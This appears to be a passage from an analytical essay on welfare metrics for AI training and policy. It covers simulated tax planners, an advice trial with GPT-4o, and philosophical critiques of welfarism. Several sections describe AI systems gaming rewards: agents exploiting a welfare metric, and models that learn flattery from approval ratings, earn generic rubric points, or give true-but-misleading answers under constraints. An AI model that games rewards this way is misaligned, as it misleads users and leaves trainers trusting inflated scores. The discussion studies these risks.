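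The learned taxes beat a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez by 8% on a measure of total welfare that gave poorer workers more weight, and by 12% on equality multiplied by productivity. The highest rates fell on middle incomes. Skilled workers learned to avoid tax by shifting income between periods. In a simpler economy where the best taxes were already known, the planner found them, which is good evidence that the method can optimize a given score. But Rawat calls the four-worker result suggestive rather than decisive, because it depends on the chosen welfare function and on workers having only the options in the simulation.

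Later simulations have up to 10,000 households, but they can still be unrealistic. In one with 1,000 simulated people, the learned policy improved GDP per person nineteenfold over the 2022 US income tax. No tax reform will make Americans 19 times richer, so the result reflects the simulated economy more than the American one.

### Language models as taxpayers

Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, used language models as the workers. Each of 100 workers was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with a prompt describing a fictional person, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who resented high taxes. The researchers drew the workers' earning power and demographic details from US census data. The workers chose their weekly hours, and a planner, also a language model, adjusted the tax rates in seven income brackets. The program trained the models by writing past results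 into their prompts, which they used to make better choices, rather than by changing the models themselves.

The planner reached 62% of the best achievable welfare when it changed taxes every 8 steps, before workers had adjusted, and 90% when it waited 128 steps. Waiting longer brought no further gain. Waiting 128 steps in a simulation takes only computing time, but people in a real economy may take years to change jobs or retrain. A planner that judged a reform before they had adjusted would make the same mistake as one that waited only 8 steps.

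Karten and colleagues report that their planner improved welfare compared with the Saez formula. Their welfare function was

$$S = \sum_i \frac{u_i}{z_i}$$

where $u_i$ is a worker's utility, which rises with income after tax and falls with hours worked, and $z_i$ is the worker's income before tax. Dividing by income gives poorer people more weight, so someone earning $20,000 counts nine times as much as someone earning $180,000. But it also has a strange consequence. If a policy halves a worker's earnings and leaves their utility unchanged, that worker's contribution to the score doubles, although nobody is better off.

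One version of the simulation also deducted utility from workers who were dissatisfied with their taxes. A language model classified each worker as satisfied or not, and language models also set the penalty so that a tax rate one bracket away from what a worker wanted would halve their utility. Real taxpayers might care much more or much less than that, and the census data that make the workers' incomes realistic don't cover how people feel about tax.

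### A high score for the wrong economy

A 2026 simulation found a way to score well that the metric's creator did not want. Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, proposes a welfare metric for governing AI's effects on the economy. It multiplies three components, agency ($A$), wellbeing ($W$) and economic stability ($E$):

$$\text{HUF} = A \times W \times E$$

Governments would influence the score through the levels of automation, redistribution and employment. Kandasamy multiplied the score's three components so that an economy would have to do adequately on all of them.

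The simulation had three agents and three policy settings, modelled on the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries. Agents that followed rules derived from the formula came close to the intended level of automation. But agents that learned only from the reward settled on high automation and little redistribution. This solution scored well mainly because of the wellbeing component, and Kandasamy says it satisfied the metric while violating its intent.

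Multiplying the components gives a total of zero if any component is zero, but a high component can still make up for a low one. Suppose the intended economy scores 0.6 on each of agency, wellbeing and stability, for a total of 0.216. An economy that scores 0.6 for agency, 0.95 for wellbeing and 0.4 for stability has a total of 0.228, so an agent that maximizes the product will choose it over the intended one.

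Kandasamy would fix this by requiring a minimum level of redistribution, whatever the score. This is sensible, but it means that the metric alone can't determine whether an economy is good. Like Oregon's commissioners, Kandasamy trusts a judgment of the result over the formula. The simulation has only three agents, so it can't show how often real optimizers would find such solutions, but it does show that a formula designed to prevent a specific danger can still leave a way around it.

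The paper's index of economic welfare has a simpler flaw. It takes GDP per person in constant dollars, reduces it for inequality, and then divides by consumer prices, although constant dollars already account for inflation. Kandasamy defends the second adjustment as deliberate because the two price measures cover different goods. But if prices rose by 2.5% a year for 15 years while real incomes and inequality stayed the same, the index would still fall by 31%.

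### What happened to people who took the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The 2,302 participants talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests.

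Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about their hobbies. People followed advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice. Giving the model personal details about the participant raised the share who said they had followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

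The researchers combined ten questionnaires, covering depression, anxiety, sleep, life satisfaction and other topics, into one wellbeing score. One unit of the score is roughly a standard deviation. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group. By the follow-up the difference had shrunk to 0.02 (uncertainty range −0.07 to 0.04), so there was no sign of a lasting benefit or harm.

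The trial rules out the idea that a single conversation about a problem typically makes people much happier within weeks, but its result is easy to overstate. It compared advice on a problem with a chat about hobbies rather than with no conversation. Two or three weeks is also too short to judge advice about changing careers, and newer models may give better advice than GPT-4o.

A small benefit could still make a 20-minute conversation worthwhile. Suppose a standard deviation of life satisfaction is 2 points, and advice raises satisfaction by 0.05 standard deviations, or 0.1 points, for three weeks. That is 0.1 × 3/52 ≈ 0.006 WELLBYs, worth about £75 at the Treasury's value of £13,000 per WELLBY.

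### How many people it takes to grade an answer

The smaller the effect, the more people a trial needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people. For $d = 0.05$, this gives about 6,300 per group, or 12,600 to compare two pieces of advice. With only one person in each group, the person who got the better advice would report higher wellbeing just 51.4% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

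Asking people about their wellbeing beforehand reduces how many are needed, because adjusting for their earlier answers removes some of the lasting differences between them. If earlier and later answers to a life satisfaction question correlate at 0.6, the adjustment cuts 6,300 to about 4,000. Luettgau and colleagues did better still by using long questionnaires. With only about 1,000 people on each side of the comparison, they detected a benefit of 0.05 from giving the model personal details.

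Even 1,000 people per answer is far too many for training. DeepSeek's training run graded 512 answers at each of 10,400 steps. Testing the answers from a single step would take 512,000 people, and waiting two weeks after every step would take 400 years. For personal advice, a trainer also can't find 1,000 people with the same job offer, savings and family to try it on.

A company could instead collect one noisy outcome per conversation and let the errors average out over millions of users. Laukkonen and colleagues cite a figure of more than a billion people using AI systems each month, so there are enough users. Training on these outcomes might teach a model general habits, such as asking about someone's savings before suggesting that they resign. But the company would have to ask people about their lives weeks later and work out which of their many conversations had made a difference. Those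 who replied might also differ from those who didn't.

Trials are much better suited to comparing whole models. If each participant cost £15, testing two versions of a model on 12,600 people would cost £189,000, which a large AI company can easily afford before a major release. The company would learn which version left people better off on average, but not which answers caused the difference.

### Approval as a reward

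Training therefore relies on faster proxies, and the fastest is whether the user likes the answer. A company can collect approval from every conversation at almost no cost, and people often know whether advice was useful. But Laukkonen and colleagues warn that users may prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to real understanding.

Suppose a man with two months' savings asks whether to quit his job and start a business. One answer praises his courage and gives him a plan, and 90% of users in his position approve of it. Another advises him to find his first customers before he resigns, and 70% approve. Training on approval favours the first answer, even if it leaves more people unable to pay their rent. He rates the advice when he receives it, six months before he will know which answer was better.

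Waiting a few weeks before asking doesn't solve the problem. In the UK trial, people who had followed the model's advice rated how much it had helped them about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. The gap was the same for advice about personal problems and suggestions about hobbies. This may be because people who make an effort to follow advice want to believe it was worthwhile. If so, a reward based on their ratings would favour persuasive advice over good advice.

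Flattery may also make advice more persuasive. Luettgau and colleagues found that participants were more likely to follow advice when the model had flattered them more. The analysis was exploratory, and a broader measure of telling users what they want to hear showed no clear link to following advice. Still, a company that rewards a model whenever people take its advice has reason to check whether the model is becoming more flattering.

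### Rubrics and how to exploit them

A rubric doesn't depend on the user's opinion, and a language model can apply it in seconds. The rubric's criteria can include things users dislike hearing, such as the risk of running out of money.

The criteria can still reward the wrong answer. Suppose a rubric for career advice gives one point each for showing empathy, naming a risk, offering alternatives and suggesting professional help. A model can earn all four with a paragraph that would suit anyone. A specific answer, such as "ask your employer for six months' unpaid leave before you resign", might earn only one, for offering an alternative. Training would raise the model's score while making its advice more generic, and the trainer might mistake the higher score for real improvement, as *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* warns.

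Writing a better rubric is difficult because experts disagree about how to apply one. For the UK trial, clinicians, career coaches and counsellors wrote rubrics for harmful advice and graded about 6,700 examples from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then excluded the least consistent graders and dropped the examples on which the rest still disagreed.

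A small language model trained on the remaining examples gave the correct grade 70% of the time. It was 96% accurate at telling safe advice from clearly harmful advice, a task that left out the middle grade. Rubrics therefore seem much better at catching bad advice than at ranking acceptable advice. However, the test was easier than real conversations because the researchers had removed the most disputed cases.

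A filter that works well for blocking harmful messages can still work badly as a training reward. The researchers used a filter to block potentially harmful messages during the trial. After reviewing the blocked messages, they judged that 0.09% of all the messages the model wrote were potentially harmful, or 9 in every 10,000. A filter that wrongly flagged 4% of harmless messages would also flag about 400 harmless ones in every 10,000. These errors do little damage when the filter only blocks messages, because the model writes another reply. But if training penalised every flagged message, nearly all the penalties would fall on harmless advice, and the model might learn to avoid saying anything specific. In the trial, instructing the model to be safe reduced how much advice it gave, but had no clear effect on how often it produced harmful advice.

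### Testing fast scores against slow ones

A company could train models on approval or rubric scores, then run trials to check whether the models that score higher leave people better off. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest looking for early signs of long-term flourishing, such as whether users feel more capable and in control. Each sign would need testing, because raising a measure that predicts wellbeing may not improve wellbeing.

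For example, participants who had discussed a problem and followed the advice gained 0.11 more in wellbeing by the follow-up than those who hadn't followed it. Following advice may therefore be a useful proxy, but the difference could also arise because people who were already motivated to change their lives were more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

The trial was too small to show which explanation is right. Discussing a problem raised the share of people who followed advice by 16 percentage points. Even if following the advice caused the whole gain of 0.11, average wellbeing would rise by only 0.16 × 0.11, or about 0.018. By the same formula as before, a trial that measured wellbeing only at the end would need nearly 50,000 people in each group to detect that rise. Measuring it at the start as well would reduce the number to perhaps 8,000, if the questionnaires were as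 good as those in the UK trial. That is still several times as many people as took part.

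## What a high welfare score can leave out

Suppose large trials showed how satisfied everyone would be after each answer a model could give. Two answers could still have the same score even though most people thought one was clearly better. Whether those people are mistaken depends on whether welfarism is true. Welfarism is the view that how good an outcome is depends only on how well off individuals are in it. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, distinguishes this view from utilitarianism, which adds that people's welfare should be combined by adding it up. A welfarist can instead care most about whoever is worst off.

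### An opinion on a novel

A retired teacher has written a bad novel and asks an AI system whether it is any good. If the system calls it brilliant, he will spend ten happy years writing sequels and never learn that his friends don't finish them. If it tells him the truth, he will be miserable for a month, then join a writing group and slowly improve. His life satisfaction averages 7 over the ten years either way, even though the flattering answer leaves him wrong about something he cares about.

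The best-known argument that truth matters apart from how people feel is in the philosopher Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would not know they were in the tank, and would presumably rate their lives 10. Nozick thought people would still refuse to spend their lives there, because they want to actually do things, be a certain kind of person, and have contact with a reality that people didn't build.

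According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% of the participants in a study by Dan Weijers turned the machine down, but about a third of them had rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break. People also tend to prefer whatever they already have. When Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in the machine, about half chose to leave if they were told only that their real life was different, and 13% chose to leave if they were told that their real life was in a prison. Weijers also asked about a stranger who had already spent half her life in the machine, and 55% thought she should choose it.

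Many people would give up reality for enough pleasure, but they may still value reality. The novelist doesn't have to give up any satisfaction for the truth, so his situation is closer to that of the person whose friends are all secretly pretending. In the philosopher Shelly Kagan's version, two businessmen have identical experiences but only one is really loved, and most people think the loved man has the better life. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that his life is morally better because it contributes more to the world, but that this doesn't make it better for him. Their reply works less well for the novelist, since hardly anyone reads his books in either case.

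It is easy, however, to prefer the truth when flattery wouldn't make him more satisfied. If flattery would raise his satisfaction to 7.5 and the truth would leave it at 7, a grader would have to decide how many points the truth is worth, and couldn't get that number from the satisfaction scores.

### Moving house by vote or by order

Suppose a council wants to move 200 people from a damp tower block into new houses. It could explain the plan and let the residents vote for it, or it could move them without consulting them. A year later, average life satisfaction has risen from 5 to 7 in both cases, a gain of 400 WELLBYs.

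In this case the score omits autonomy, people's authority over their own lives. Defenders of autonomy can accept that people are sometimes wrong about what is good for them. A surgeon who operates without permission wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds, and the council likewise wrongs the residents even if they come to love their new houses.

Sen's related objection is that someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may eat equally little, but only the first could eat if he wanted to. He therefore proposes judging how people are doing by their capabilities, or what they are able to do and be. *Welfare, Resources, and Capabilities*, a review of his book *Inequality Reexamined*, reports his argument that information about preferences alone is too weak a basis for judging what is good for a society. Judging by capabilities would take into account that the residents who voted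 could have stayed. But a list of capabilities is another dashboard, so someone has to weigh its items. Autonomy also has limits, since few people would want the council to wait for a vote if the tower were about to collapse.

### Who gets the extra point

A programme could raise 100 people's life satisfaction from 3 to 4, or 100 other people's from 8 to 9. Both options produce 100 WELLBYs a year, but most people would rather help the first group. Sen makes the stronger objection that policymakers who maximise the sum can make inequality worse as well as ignore it.

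Suppose two people share £50,000 a year. The first person's welfare is the square root of their income in thousands of pounds. The second has a disability and gets half as much welfare from any given income. Total welfare is highest when the first person gets £40,000 and the second gets £10,000, so the disabled person has less money as well as getting less from it.

This is an objection to adding up welfare without weights, and a welfarist can answer it by adding them. Matthew Adler, an American legal scholar, defends social welfare functions that count a gain for more if the person receiving it is worse off. If $w_i$ is person $i$'s welfare, a common version is

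$$W = \sum_i \frac{w_i^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much priority the worse-off receive. (When $\gamma$ is 1, the formula becomes the sum of the logarithms of $w_i$.) The table shows how each value of $\gamma$ would divide the £50,000:

| $\gamma$ | First person's income | Disabled person's income | Their welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £40,000 | £10,000 | 6.3 and 1.6 | 7.9 |
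| 1 | £25,000 | £25,000 | 5.0 and 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | £19,300 | £30,700 | 4.4 and 2.8 | 7.2 |
| Very large | £10,000 | £40,000 | 3.2 and 3.2 | 6.3 |

With $\gamma$ at 0, the formula is an ordinary sum. With a very large $\gamma$, it approaches a rule that Sen calls leximin, which ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is and uses the next worst-off only to break ties. Under leximin, it would be right to take almost everything from a million comfortable people to make one miserable person very slightly better off, so most people would choose something between leximin and a sum. NICE's severity weights are a cruder attempt at such a compromise.

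The distributional weights also depend on the neutral point, the satisfaction level at which welfare is zero. With $\gamma$ at 1 and a neutral point of 0, a rise in satisfaction from 3 to 4 counts 2.4 times as much as a rise from 8 to 9. With a neutral point of 2, it counts 4.5 times as much. Anyone who uses these weights therefore has to take a position on when life is worth living, which is disputed.

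Nozick points out that people also care how happiness is distributed within a life. Most would prefer a life that improves to one that declines, even if both contain the same total happiness. A simple sum gives the same score to a life that rises steadily from 4 to 8 and one that falls steadily from 8 to 4. Discounting makes this worse because it gives the early years more weight, so the declining life scores higher.

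### A promise, a tax and a torturer

In 1930 the British philosopher W. D. Ross described a choice between keeping a promise, which would bring the person who received it 1,000 units of good, and breaking it to bring someone else 1,001. Ross thought it was obviously wrong to break a promise for so small a gain. If both options brought 1,000 units, their scores would be equal, yet nearly everyone would keep the promise. Only the person who received the promise has a claim on the person who made it.

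Sen used an example with a similar structure to show that rights matter:

| Outcome | Poor man's welfare | Rich man's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 4 | 10 |
| A tax moves food from the rich man to the poor man | 7 | 8 |
| The poor man, a sadist, tortures the rich man | 7 | 8 |

Someone who supports the tax and judges outcomes only by welfare has to support the torture too. Distributional weights can't distinguish the two cases, because each man's welfare is the same in both. In *Utilitarianism and Welfarism* (1979), Sen criticises utilitarianism without disputing that consequences determine what is right. A critic can count the torture itself as a bad consequence, in addition to the pain it causes.

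To condemn the torture but not the tax, critics of welfarism have to accept that one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anyone. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004) prove a version of a theorem that if two outcomes are equally good whenever everyone is equally well off in both, then under certain further conditions any ranking of outcomes must depend on welfare alone, even when other information is available. Critics can reply that torture wrongs the rich man even though the tax would leave him equally badly off, but some people find it hard to see what makes an outcome worse if nobody is worse off.

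### The case for counting only welfare

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng defended welfarism against Sen in *Welfarism* (1981). In *Welfarism and Utilitarianism* (1990), he argues that most objections to it confuse things valuable for their effects with things valuable in themselves. People may condemn torture so firmly because a society that permits it is terrifying to live in, and the reaction persists even when a philosopher's example rules out those effects.

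This is a strong reply in practice. Users will soon stop trusting a system about medicines if it lies to them about novels, and if a council sends removal vans to one neighbourhood, residents of the next will be ready to fight it. If honest and dishonest advice get the same score, the most likely reason is that someone measured too few people for too short a time.

Ng's argument that only welfare matters in itself is less convincing. He imagines a world whose inhabitants can perceive things but can't feel happiness or misery, and claims that nothing there would matter morally. He infers that in our world, too, things matter only through their effects on feelings. But that doesn't follow. Fire needs oxygen, but other things also affect how it burns. Similarly, truth and promises might matter only where there are beings with feelings, but still matter there for reasons other than how those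 beings feel.

Ng also imagines a rich planet and a poor one, too far apart to help or learn from each other. If each knew about the other, both would be miserable, so he concludes the knowledge would be bad. Most people would agree, but they could still think the knowledge has some value, which the misery outweighs.

*A Happy Choice* (Frijters, Clark and colleagues, 2019) bears on how often the omitted goods change a decision. It returns to the study in which people chose between options such as more sleep and more income. Their expected happiness explained 38% of the variation in their choices, and adding eleven other considerations raised this only to 41%, so in everyday decisions the other goods mostly accompany happiness. The study is weaker evidence about deception or torture, which can be rare and still matter a great deal.

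Perhaps the best argument for scores is that people who refuse to use numbers still make trade-offs. A transport ministry may say it can't put a price on life, then spend £5 million on a signalling system that will save one person and refuse £200,000 for a safer crossing that would save another. The £5 million could have paid for 25 such crossings and saved 25 people instead of one, but without a score, perhaps nobody would notice.

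Welfare scores can be useful without being the goal. The economist Marc Fleurbaey and two colleagues, quoted by the Happier Lives Institute, accept that researchers can now measure satisfaction meaningfully. But they object that easier measurement "does not give any new normative reason to rely on it".

### Whose welfare goes into the sum

Before adding up welfare, someone has to decide whether to count only people alive now or also those who will or might exist. That choice can change a decision. If fertility treatment costs £70,000 per birth and each child lives for 70 healthy years, then counting the child's years puts the cost at £1,000 per QALY without discounting, far less than most medicines. If only the parents' health counts, the treatment may produce almost no QALYs.

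A policy that creates new lives can raise the total welfare score while lowering the average. In a country of 10 million people with an average satisfaction of 7, a policy that encourages larger families might add a million people with a satisfaction of 5 and leave everyone else's unchanged. If the neutral point is 2, the new lives add 3 million WELLBYs a year, so the total rises. But the average falls to about 6.8, so a government that maximized the average would reject the policy, even though nobody would be worse off and the new people would have lives well worth living.

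Each method has consequences that most people reject. A billion people at 2.1, barely above the neutral point of 2, have a total of 100 million points above neutral, twice the total for the 10 million people at 7. Judged by totals, the larger population is better, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Judging by averages can lead to something worse. If everyone alive were in agony, with a satisfaction of 0, creating someone in slightly milder agony at 0.5 would raise the average and so count as an improvement.

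Counting only people who will exist whatever we do avoids both results, but it gives no reason to avoid conceiving a child who would certainly suffer. Ng believes separating ideal morality from self-interest resolves the conflict between total and average welfare. Self-interest might explain why people resist crowding in their own country, but many also prefer the smaller, happier population when comparing two imaginary planets where they would never live.

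People who will certainly exist can also count for very little. At a constant discount rate of 3.5%, a healthy year 200 years from now counts for about a thousandth of one today. Life satisfaction surveys can't include future people, and this year's GDP includes the sale of oil but not the damage that burning it will do to them.

The three metrics leave out animals almost entirely. If farmers put hens in smaller cages and eggs become cheaper, real GDP may rise, but none of the metrics measures what happens to the hens. This is a fault of the metrics rather than of welfarism, since Ng's argument applies to any being that can be happy or miserable. Nozick thought that even counting animals' feelings might not be enough. He argued that if more than experience matters for people, someone who thinks only experience matters for animals has to explain the difference.

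Surveys also miss many living people. Household surveys usually exclude people in prisons, in care homes or on the streets, whose lives are often among the hardest. Frijters and colleagues recommend life satisfaction as the main measure for governments but acknowledge that very small children and people who can't communicate need a different measure. A parent or carer can answer for them, but then someone else is judging what their lives are like, which is a problem life satisfaction was supposed to solve.

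### Choosing the measure in public

The value judgments behind a number are easy to forget once a study has produced it. The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova calls statements such as "long commutes lower well-being" mixed claims. *Can the science of well-being be objective?* defines a mixed claim as a hypothesis about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgment. Timing a commute requires no such judgment, but before measuring well-being, a researcher has to decide whether it consists of pleasant feelings, satisfaction or something else, and so take a position on what is good for people.

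Researchers could try to avoid this by saying only that *if* well-being is life satisfaction, long commutes lower it. The philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed something similar in 1961. Alexandrova replies that someone still has to choose which definitions to study, and that researchers make further value judgments throughout their work, such as which kinds of parental involvement are healthy for a child. She doesn't want scientists to leave these judgments to philosophers either, because psychologists who know what orphanages do to children have good reason to think that a secure attachment to an adult is part of a child's well-being.

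She worries that researchers may impose a definition that the people they study have good reason to reject, or may fail to notice that they have made a value judgment. Unemployment illustrates both dangers. Frijters and colleagues criticise diaries in which people rate their previous day, partly because these give the "unlikely" result that unemployment doesn't make people unhappy. But unemployed people might feel fine from hour to hour and still think their lives are going badly. Rejecting the diaries because of this result amounts to deciding that people's judgments of their lives matter more than their moods.

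Alexandrova asks researchers to state their value judgments and check whether a finding holds on every serious definition of well-being. If it doesn't, she wants the public to help choose the definition. A representative sample of the people affected would discuss the options with well-being scholars, the researchers doing the measuring and the officials who will use the results, and the group would try to agree. Her model is a consultation by the UK's Office for National Statistics between 2010 and 2012, which asked the public whether its proposed measures of national well-being were complete. She concedes that such exercises are expensive and may not work.

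In *Democratising Measurement*, Alexandrova and Fabian describe working with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity that wanted to know whether its clients were thriving. The charity had found that standard wellbeing questions barely picked up the difference its help made. After 1,550 clients answered a survey, a group of charity staff, academics and people who had experienced financial hardship conducted 23 interviews with one another and drafted a definition of thriving. Another 12 people with experience of hardship then suggested changes. By the time of the article, the group had agreed on what thriving meant but did not have a tested scale for it.

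Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, doubts that such a process can produce a good scale. Early earthquake scales used effects that mattered to the public, such as "general panic", but nobody could show that the steps between levels were equal. Seismologists got precise measurements only after they stopped letting public concerns shape the scale. This is a good reason not to expect a precise WELLBY from a public meeting. But well-being, unlike the size of an earthquake, might depend on what people care about, so researchers who ignored those concerns could end up with a precise measure of something else.

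### Vetoes, committees and constraints

A company could also use a welfare score as a veto instead of maximizing it. It would discard any answer that a model expects to lower the user's satisfaction by more than one point, and choose among the rest on other grounds. Because the veto only removes the answers with the worst scores, it doesn't favor the ones whose scores are most overestimated. But flattery about the novel would still pass. Advice that helped the user cheat a business partner would pass too, unless the company also predicted the partner's satisfaction. And the veto would block advice to take the job abroad for someone who would be less satisfied there but believes in the work.

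A committee can treat the score as one piece of evidence, as NICE's committees do. It can ask whether the residents agreed to move or whether the council had promised them something else. However, another committee might decide the same case differently, and a precise figure such as £24,000 per QALY can lead a committee to neglect considerations that nobody has measured. Animals and future people can't attend the meetings. A committee also can't meet about every question people ask a chatbot. It could write rules for the chatbot instead, but a model could exploit them as it could any rubric.

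The third approach is to maximize the score within fixed limits, which philosophers call side constraints, such as never deceiving or coercing anyone. These would rule out the lie about the novel and the removal vans. But a system that maximizes satisfaction without lying will search for answers that are true but misleading, such as praising the novel's title without mentioning the plot.

Following constraints without exceptions can also be terrible in emergencies. A strict rule against lying forbids lying to a murderer about where the intended victim is hiding, which nearly everyone would do. Allowing a lie when enough welfare is at stake requires deciding how much is enough, which is the trade-off the constraint was supposed to avoid. Constraints can also conflict. If a woman has promised to keep a friend's secret, and someone asks her about it directly when silence would give the answer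 away, she can't both keep her promise and avoid deceiving anyone.
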